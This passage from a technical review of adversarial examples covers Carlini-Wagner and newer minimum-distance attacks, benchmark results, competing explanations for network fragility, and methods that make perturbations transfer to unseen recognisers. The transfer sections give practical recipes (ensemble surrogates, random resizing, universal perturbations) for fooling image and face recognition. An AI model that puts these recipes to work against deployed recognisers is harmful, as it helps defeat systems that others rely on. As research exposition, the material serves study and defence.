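If τ is 0.45, the two pixels above add 0.05 and 0.04 to the penalty, and gradient descent reduces both. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the search finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Seventeen reductions bring τ to about 0.17, close to the average distance the attack reached on MNIST.

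### Comparison with earlier attacks

Before the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) were the main methods for finding small L2 and L0 changes, respectively. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, with flat boundaries between the classes, and calculates the shortest step to the nearest boundary. For the four-pixel classifier, that single step is exact and has length 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the smallest FGSM step that changes the answer. A real network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool recalculates and steps again until the network gives a wrong label, no matter which one.

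JSMA works in the opposite direction to the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. It starts with no pixels altered and alters them two at a time, choosing the pair that most raises the target class's score while lowering those of the other classes.

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each of the three datasets. For FGSM and the iterative method, they searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image. The figures below are averages for randomly chosen target labels. If an attack sometimes failed, its average covers only the successes, and its success rate follows in brackets.

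| Attack | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA (better of two versions) | L0 | 45 | 58 | none (0%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image. An L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about three pixels from black to white, or changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.06. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it would have had to examine tens of billions of pairs of values at each step.

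DeepFool has no entry because it can't target a particular label. The fair comparison uses the easiest wrong label for each image. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack then needed an average distance of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, 0.17 compared with 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 compared with 0.91 on ImageNet.

The Carlini-Wagner attack had a much smaller advantage for L∞. The iterative method came close on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and did better in one case, the easiest target on CIFAR-10, where it needed an average change of 0.0078 against the new attack's 0.0092. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the new attacks as never worse than earlier ones. On ImageNet, even plain FGSM matched the new attack at 0.004 when any wrong label counted as success. FGSM did badly in the table because one step is a poor way to reach a particular label.

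Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they could get any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which shifts it by one brightness level. Their averages don't quite support this. One level is a distance of 0.004, but the average distance was 0.006 (one and a half levels) for random target labels and 0.01 (two and a half levels) for the least likely label.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. JSMA's creators had done the same and could clearly recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5 in their results. With Carlini and Wagner's attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. A stronger search evidently finds changes that have less to do with what people see.

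### What it costs, and how close it gets

The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than the iterative method. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. That is 200,000 gradient calculations per image, while FGSM needs one. Many of these steps were a precaution, since Adam usually got within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

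No attack took longer than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for someone altering one portrait, but a problem for researchers testing a defence on thousands of pictures. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), the L∞ attack took so much computation that the test covered only 100 images. On MNIST it combined 8 values of c with 30 thresholds and allowed 2,000 steps for each combination, or up to 480,000 steps per image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time, though the attack then no longer searches for the best balance.

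The Carlini-Wagner attack yields the smallest change it could find, but a smaller one may exist. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how to find the true minimum with a program called Reluplex, which checks whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. The distance shrinks until Reluplex proves that there is none, and the last example found is then the minimum.

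*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this method to check the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten MNIST digits, with all nine wrong labels as targets for each. The attack supplied a first example, and Reluplex searched for one closer to the original image. Some searches ran out of time even on these small images, and the method is too slow for large networks, so nobody can say how far the attack's result for a photograph is from the minimum.

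### Faster attacks since then

Most later attacks avoid running a separate search for each value of c. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) replaces c with a radius around the original image. After each gradient step, it moves the altered image to that distance from the original. If the altered image fools the network, the radius shrinks by a few per cent, and if it doesn't, the radius grows. The search soon stays near the decision boundary, and DDN keeps the closest image that fooled the network. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) applies a similar idea to all the usual distance measures. The augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks (ALMA) still weighs distance against misclassification but adjusts the weight during a single run.

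Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of the attacks had found, with 100 for a perfect match. These are L2 scores on three of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on adversarial examples | Certified defence |
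|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 88.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, best implementation | 96.0 | 95.5 | 60.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, worst implementation | 65.3 | 68.8 | 44.0 |
| DeepFool, best implementation | 67.2 | 50.0 | 58.0 |

DDN had the best average over all five CIFAR-10 networks, at 92.9, while the best Carlini-Wagner implementation averaged about 82. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Carlini-Wagner attack, because most of its implementations use 10,000 steps for every value of c by default, and Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. Even so, it nearly matched the newer attacks on the undefended network, where the choice of software made far more difference than the choice between the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN.

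The L∞ version did much worse. It was among the five weakest L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and by far the slowest of those five. DeepFool remains useful mainly for its speed. On the undefended network it took 21 seconds, while the best Carlini-Wagner implementation took 262.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length, and that few use Adam. The top-ranked ones reduce their steps as they go. Auto-PGD tied with DDN for L2 on CIFAR-10, although it works within a fixed limit on the size of the change. To find the smallest change with it, they ran it repeatedly, doubling or halving the limit until they had bracketed the smallest one that worked, and then narrowed the bracket.

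*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of minimum-distance attacks, did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack or DeepFool. It started with seven methods, including DDN, FMN, ALMA and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own radius, and used an algorithm to divide a fixed amount of computation among them. For L2, the algorithm selected ALMA, the new Auto-PGD and a method called PDGD, and gave no computation to DDN. An attack that does well on average adds little to a combination if the other attacks already find the same examples.

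The chosen teams were at least as strong as AutoAttack, the standard suite, on all 13 test networks at the usual L2 budgets. With the most computation, they left the networks 1.5 percentage points less accurate on average than AutoAttack did. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the team. For L∞, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. Scionis and colleagues caution that their pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks.

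Researchers still use the original attack as a familiar test of new networks. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as stronger than FGSM but requiring more computation.

Minimizing the distance doesn't determine how the change is spread over the picture. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that limit the sum of all the changes, known as L1. These attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. Capping FMN's change to each value at 8/255 lowered its success rate on an ImageNet classifier only from 89.7% to 88.8%, while the typical largest change shrank by 84%. In separate ImageNet comparisons, some capped perturbations also scored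 better on two measures of how different an image looks to people.

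## Why can a small change move a network's output so far?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they lie in countless tiny pockets spread through the space of images, much like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A test image picked at random would almost never fall into a pocket but would always have one close by. They thought these pockets exist because deep networks are highly nonlinear. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the cause is linearity instead.

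### Many small changes that add up

When FGSM attacks a linear classifier, every change of ε pushes the score the same way. If the classifier has n weights with an average size of m, the score moves by

ε · m · n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level, the score moves by about 5.9, enough to take a logistic classifier from 95% confidence in "yes" to 95% confidence in "no".

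Random noise is mostly harmless because its effects largely cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each input's change, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. When all the weights have the same size, the total is typically around ε · m · √n, or 0.015 here. The coordinated change is √n, or 388, times as strong. Random changes would need steps of 388 brightness levels to match it, but the full range is only 255.

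Several results suggest that real networks are nearly linear. When Goodfellow and his co-authors moved a digit image along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network changed in straight-line segments. Once the label was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets. Carlini and Wagner's measurements of the target's logit, described above, were also nearly linear.

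In a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is very nonlinear, each unit responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. FGSM still made an RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. According to the paper, linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

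Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the original score is also a sum of n terms. If a larger image has the same mix of weights and pixel values, that sum grows with n too, so a change of ε per pixel is the same share of it as before. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and raising it to 99% took an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

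They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100 image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half. Flipping a black image's label meant turning its right half through grey towards white, which would change a person's answer too.

Finally, Tanay and Griffin object that the perturbation for 3s and 7s, which Goodfellow and his co-authors had found unrecognisable, looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7. It is also plainly visible, whereas the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on ImageNet is faint and looks like static.

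The objection about dimension seems right, but it doesn't affect the comparison with noise, since a coordinated change moves the score √n times as far as a random one, whatever the size of the original score. Linearity doesn't explain why changing pixels by one brightness level can be enough on ImageNet, while MNIST requires a change of a quarter of the range from black to white.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

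Tanay and Griffin looked for the answer in directions along which the data hardly vary. Suppose that the first pixel is 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other, while the second pixel is always 0.5. The sensible rule checks whether the first pixel is above 0.5, and an image has to move by 0.2 to cross that boundary. But consider the rule

(x₁ − 0.5) + 10 · (x₂ − 0.5) > 0.

It gives every image in the data the same label as the sensible rule, because the second term is always zero for those images, so no test on ordinary images could distinguish the two rules. But its boundary is only 0.02 away, and changing the second pixel by slightly more than that flips the label.

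Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They measure it as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. In the example, the angle is 84 degrees. If the data do vary a little in the neglected direction, tilting lowers accuracy slightly. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction was a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the label of 0.2% of the data.

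A measurement on MNIST suggests that a small change can push real data across a boundary even when very few examples lie beyond it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew a flat boundary perpendicular to a direction in which the digits hardly vary. Only 0.01% of digits lay beyond it, yet the average L2 distance to it was 0.084. With a boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, 1% of digits lay beyond it and the average distance was 6.59.

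The mathematics of tilting covers only linear classifiers. For these, Tanay and Griffin found that a strong enough penalty on large weights during training prevents the most severe tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, but only as a conjecture that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) removes the tilt.

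### Geometry in many dimensions

Some researchers suspected that no classifier could avoid the problem. Gilmer and colleagues studied a task simple enough to analyse completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million examples, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. PGD still found mistakes on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

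They proved that this is close to unavoidable for any classifier that makes some mistakes. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations beyond which a share μ of a bell curve lies. For μ = 1% that number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to about two in a million.

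Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point is the pole. The points a network gets wrong are farthest from the rest when they form a single cap around a pole. But on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering just 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.10 above the equator, so a small change can move most points into it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images, treating each as a point in a cube because every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Take any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Then at least a share

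1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the images in that class are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label. U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over the cube.

With an even spread, U = 1, and the share is 99.97% for ε = 1. In a 224-by-224 photograph, an L2 distance of 1 is less than one brightness level per number. But a class spread evenly over the cube would consist of pictures of static. Photographs fill a tiny part of the cube, so their U is enormous. If U were 10¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 19. The guarantee is also much weaker for L∞ budgets, and it assumes a classifier that labels every point, including static.

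Shafahi and colleagues showed that dimension alone isn't the cause. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of four identical ones doubles the L2 length of both the image and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so enlarging the digits doesn't make that classifier easier to fool in principle. The enlarged 56-by-56 digits have 3,136 pixel values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool. The researchers attributed the difference to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in a digit usually match, which keeps digits in a smaller part of the cube.

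*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) points out that the early theorems came without any experiments on whether real images meet their assumptions. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) supplied a method for testing this. A dataset is "concentrated" if any set containing, say, 1% of the images is close to almost all the others. They therefore searched for sets that are close to few other images, treating each set as the mistakes of an imaginary classifier.

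In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched half spaces, each containing everything on one side of a flat boundary, and found sets that grew much less. One set held 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images and grew to only 6.3% when they added every image within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best set from the earlier method grew to 18.1%. The geometry of CIFAR-10 therefore allows a classifier with about 5% errors to withstand every attack within this budget on 93.7% of images. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained for the same budget classified 45.8% of images correctly under twenty steps of PGD.

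MNIST has a similar gap. Gilmer and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest mistake for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry allows an average distance of at least 6.59 at an error rate of 1%.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of the weakness in these datasets. But their hypothetical classifier may be impossible to train, because they construct it using the correct label of every image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the true limits on robustness depend on the labels as well as on where the images lie. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the sphere result, but as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image recognition is impossible.

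### Patterns that are real but fragile

So far the attacker has been exploiting a flaw of some kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks are often right to use the patterns that attackers change. A feature, in their terms, is any number computed from an image. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

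the average of y · f(x) is above zero.

A useful feature is robust if its average agreement with the correct label stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.01 in every photo of a cat and −0.01 in every photo of a dog. The texture would identify the animal perfectly, but an attacker who could shift its strength by 0.03 could always reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it does not favor features such as ears over the texture.

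To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then saved the image with that label. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that helps to recognise real animals and vehicles.

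In one version of the experiment, the wrong label was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat had the label "deer". A network that had learned from the visible shapes would have labelled the cats in the test set as deer and got almost everything wrong. The network still generalised to the test set, which rules out that explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found the same result.

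In a companion experiment, which is weaker evidence, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

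Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh published replies disputing how much the theory covers. Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images, which implies, by the logic of the original experiment, that these examples don't use real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Goh objected to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, because combining a useful robust signal with a useless fragile one, such as ear shape with random speckle, produces a feature that meets it. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on their mislabelled images could not have generalised if the perturbations contained only such features.

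Following up Nakkiran's point, Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example a "bug" if it exploits a quirk of one network. They identify bugs by checking whether the perturbation also changes the output of four other networks with the same design and training. The test assumes that networks trained separately in the same way learn much the same patterns.

Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time under the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts that the researchers had used in training. Under the same transformations, examples made to fool only one network went back to the correct label in 86% of cases. Bugs were common at small budgets, while larger budgets mostly produced changes to real features. Someone altering a photo that a website may crop would presumably want changes to real features.

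### More features than dimensions

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores features, whether robust or not. In a layer with two numbers, only two features can have perpendicular directions, and a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. It usually works because few features are present in any one image. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

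aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ).

Overlapping features interfere with each other's readings, and the interference adds up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the feature's reading, though each contributes only 0.01. The same ε · m · n argument applies, with features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were, the more of them a model represented. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which makes models less vulnerable, also reduced superposition, so changing either one affected the other.

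Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. There they could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity better in networks trained to withstand larger attacks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images altered by FGSM activated hardly any more. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changes.

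Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues predicted which perturbations should result from superposition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (ICML 2026). In their artificial task, each input was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. A linear network had to pass the inputs through fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers calculated the best direction of attack from the overlaps between the classes and compared it with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

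This match is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network the calculated direction is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. In another, more convincing test, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy then fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions.

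They also tested whether attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent of one another, each network arranged its class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlation across all the classes forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

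For real images they used vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches, and narrowed the layer before the final scores. They then measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". These are the CIFAR-10 results:

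| Dimensions for the ten classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The prediction worked best in networks of little practical use. With ten dimensions for ten classes, overlap in the last layer explained little about the attacks. But the correlation could be high even without a narrow layer. When more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was applied to a full-width network, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

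*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack in. Elimadi used the same kind of small model as Gorton and Lewis and gave it 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent non-robust features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at two of those levels.

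The result is clear-cut partly because of how Elimadi set up the data. The strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, and training penalised squared error, so dropping a weak feature raised the loss only about 1/900 as much as dropping a strong one. We don't yet know whether large image networks discard features in the same way.

### Which explanations fit together?

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not which directions are sensitive. Tilting, non-robust features and superposition are attempts to explain those directions, and Stevinson and colleagues describe their work as a refinement of the linear explanation. Non-robust features and superposition are also easy to combine, since the first concerns which patterns a network learns and the second how it stores them.

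Concentration fits the evidence least well as a general cause. On the spheres, a network can become more robust only by lowering its ordinary error rate. But as Gilmer and colleagues note, adversarial training has made image networks more robust without lowering theirs.

Tilting and non-robust features lead to different predictions about what a new network will learn from the mislabelled training set. If the perturbations exploit a boundary that tilts in a direction unrelated to the label, the network should learn nothing useful from them. If they change real features, it should learn to classify ordinary images. Both results occur, depending on how the attacker makes the examples, so each explanation probably covers some adversarial examples.

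The two explanations differ more sharply on when an attack transfers from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues expect transfer when both networks have learned similar non-robust features. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks transferred between networks that had learned the same classes only if the networks had also arranged those classes similarly. The two predictions are hard to tell apart on natural images, because networks trained on the same images tend to arrange the classes similarly.

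The explanations also conflict over weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Tanay and Griffin's reasoning implies that stronger weight decay should reduce tilting and make a network harder to fool, but Stevinson and colleagues warn that it can create weaknesses by squeezing features into fewer dimensions. Their weight-decay experiment doesn't settle which effect is larger, because they reported how closely the attacks followed the overlaps between classes, not how often the attacks succeeded.

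## Does an altered image fool a network its maker has never seen?

Someone altering a portrait usually has to compute the change on a surrogate for the target network, and the altered photo protects the person in it only if it also fools the target. They also usually get only one attempt. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this case "one-shot", meaning that the maker gets no feedback from the target network and so can't adjust the image.

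### Why networks share mistakes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes transfer to linearity, arguing that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. When an altered digit fooled both the paper's maxout network and its softmax network, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Across all the digits that fooled the maxout network, the softmax network chose the same wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0% of the time.

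A change can transfer even if it suits the target poorly. Write g for the slopes of the surrogate's score for the correct label, and h for the slopes of the target's. A step of size ε against the signs of g lowers the target's score by about

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + h₂ · sign(g₂) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ)).

If the target's slopes all have size m, and the signs of g and h agree on a share p of the inputs, this comes to ε · m · n · (2p − 1). If the signs agree on 51% of the inputs, the step is only 2% as effective as one computed on the target itself. But for the 224-by-224 colour photograph, with m = 0.01 and a budget of 16 brightness levels, it still lowers the score by 1.9, which would take a logistic classifier from 73% confidence in the right answer to 29%.

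Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found that their gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, yet many adversarial examples transferred. They also changed one photo in two directions and mapped how each network labelled the results. The regions where the networks gave the correct label had similar outlines, but VGG-16's region contained a small hole where only that network was wrong. An attack that looks for the smallest change may stop in such a hole and produce an image that fools no other network.

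Raising κ, the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner attack requires the wrong label to outscore the others, can help an altered image fool an unseen network. The image then lies well past the surrogate's decision boundary, and probably past the target's too if the two boundaries differ only slightly. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested examples made on one against the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and was nearly 100% at κ = 20. Reaching that rate against a network trained with defensive distillation required κ = 40.

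### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues tested transfer on 100 photos that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the photos. The changes were large, about 23 levels per value on the 0-to-255 scale, and changes of less than 2 levels transferred poorly. Targeted examples almost never kept their target label on another network, and larger changes didn't help.

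They then attacked four networks together and tested the result on the fifth. If pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the target label, the attack was to

minimise −log((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4).

A change that works on all four networks can't depend much on the quirks of one. The table gives the share of photos for which each attack succeeded on a network that wasn't used to make the altered images.

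| Target | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates | Untargeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The ResNet figures probably overstate how well the attack transfers, because when a ResNet was the target, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. None of GoogLeNet's surrogates had a similar architecture, and only 11% of targeted examples worked on it. The targeted changes were also larger than before, at about 30 levels, which would be obvious on a portrait. The untargeted changes were about 17 levels. On this evidence, avoiding recognition is much easier than passing for a particular other person.

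Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and network design they didn't know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the real content to 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks. Only 2% and 18%, respectively, got labels close to the target. In one success, a picture of rosehips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, got the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

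### Resizing and shifting during the attack

Most people don't have many good surrogates, but they can vary the image instead. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made one change to the iterative method. Before computing each gradient, their program had a 50% chance of enlarging the image by a random amount, up to about 10%, and padding the edges with black.

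The idea comes from training, where random crops and rotations keep a network from memorising its examples. Simple transformations often make an adversarial example harmless, so a perturbation that survives them can't depend on exactly how the pixels line up with one network's weights. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the images, but resizing and padding produced the adversarial examples that transferred best.

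The examples below were made on Inception v3 with a budget of 15 levels. The last column is for a second Inception v3 that was trained on adversarial examples.

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

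All four attacks fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images. Momentum and resizing work well together, but even the combination rarely fooled the adversarially trained network.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises the perturbation over many shifted copies of the image. Different networks rely on different parts of an object to identify it, and using shifted copies makes the perturbation depend less on the parts that matter to the surrogate. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but if a network responds to a shifted image much as it does to the original, averaging over the copies amounts to blurring a single gradient. Combined with random resizing and four ordinary surrogates, the method fooled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average.

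*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can reduce transfer, rather than improve it, when the surrogate is a robust network.

### One perturbation for every photo

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training pictures:

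1. Add the current v to the next picture.
2. If the label hasn't changed, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the picture across a boundary.
3. Add that change to v, and shrink v to fit the budget if necessary.
4. Repeat, going through the set several times if necessary, until v fools a large enough share of the pictures.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to compute perturbations that change each pixel value by at most 10 levels, then added each perturbation to 50,000 new pictures. Each one changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of the new pictures on the network it was made for, and 39% to 74% on five other networks. The perturbations made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best, changing more than half the labels on every other network. A perturbation made from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on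 over 30% of new pictures.

The perturbations tended to push images towards a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

A universal perturbation would suit a privacy app, which could add the same faint pattern to every photo without computing gradients. But if a recogniser's operator obtained the pattern, they could train the recogniser on it or try to subtract it. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on pictures with such patterns, a newly computed pattern fooled it 76% of the time, down from 94%.

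### Learning from the target's answers

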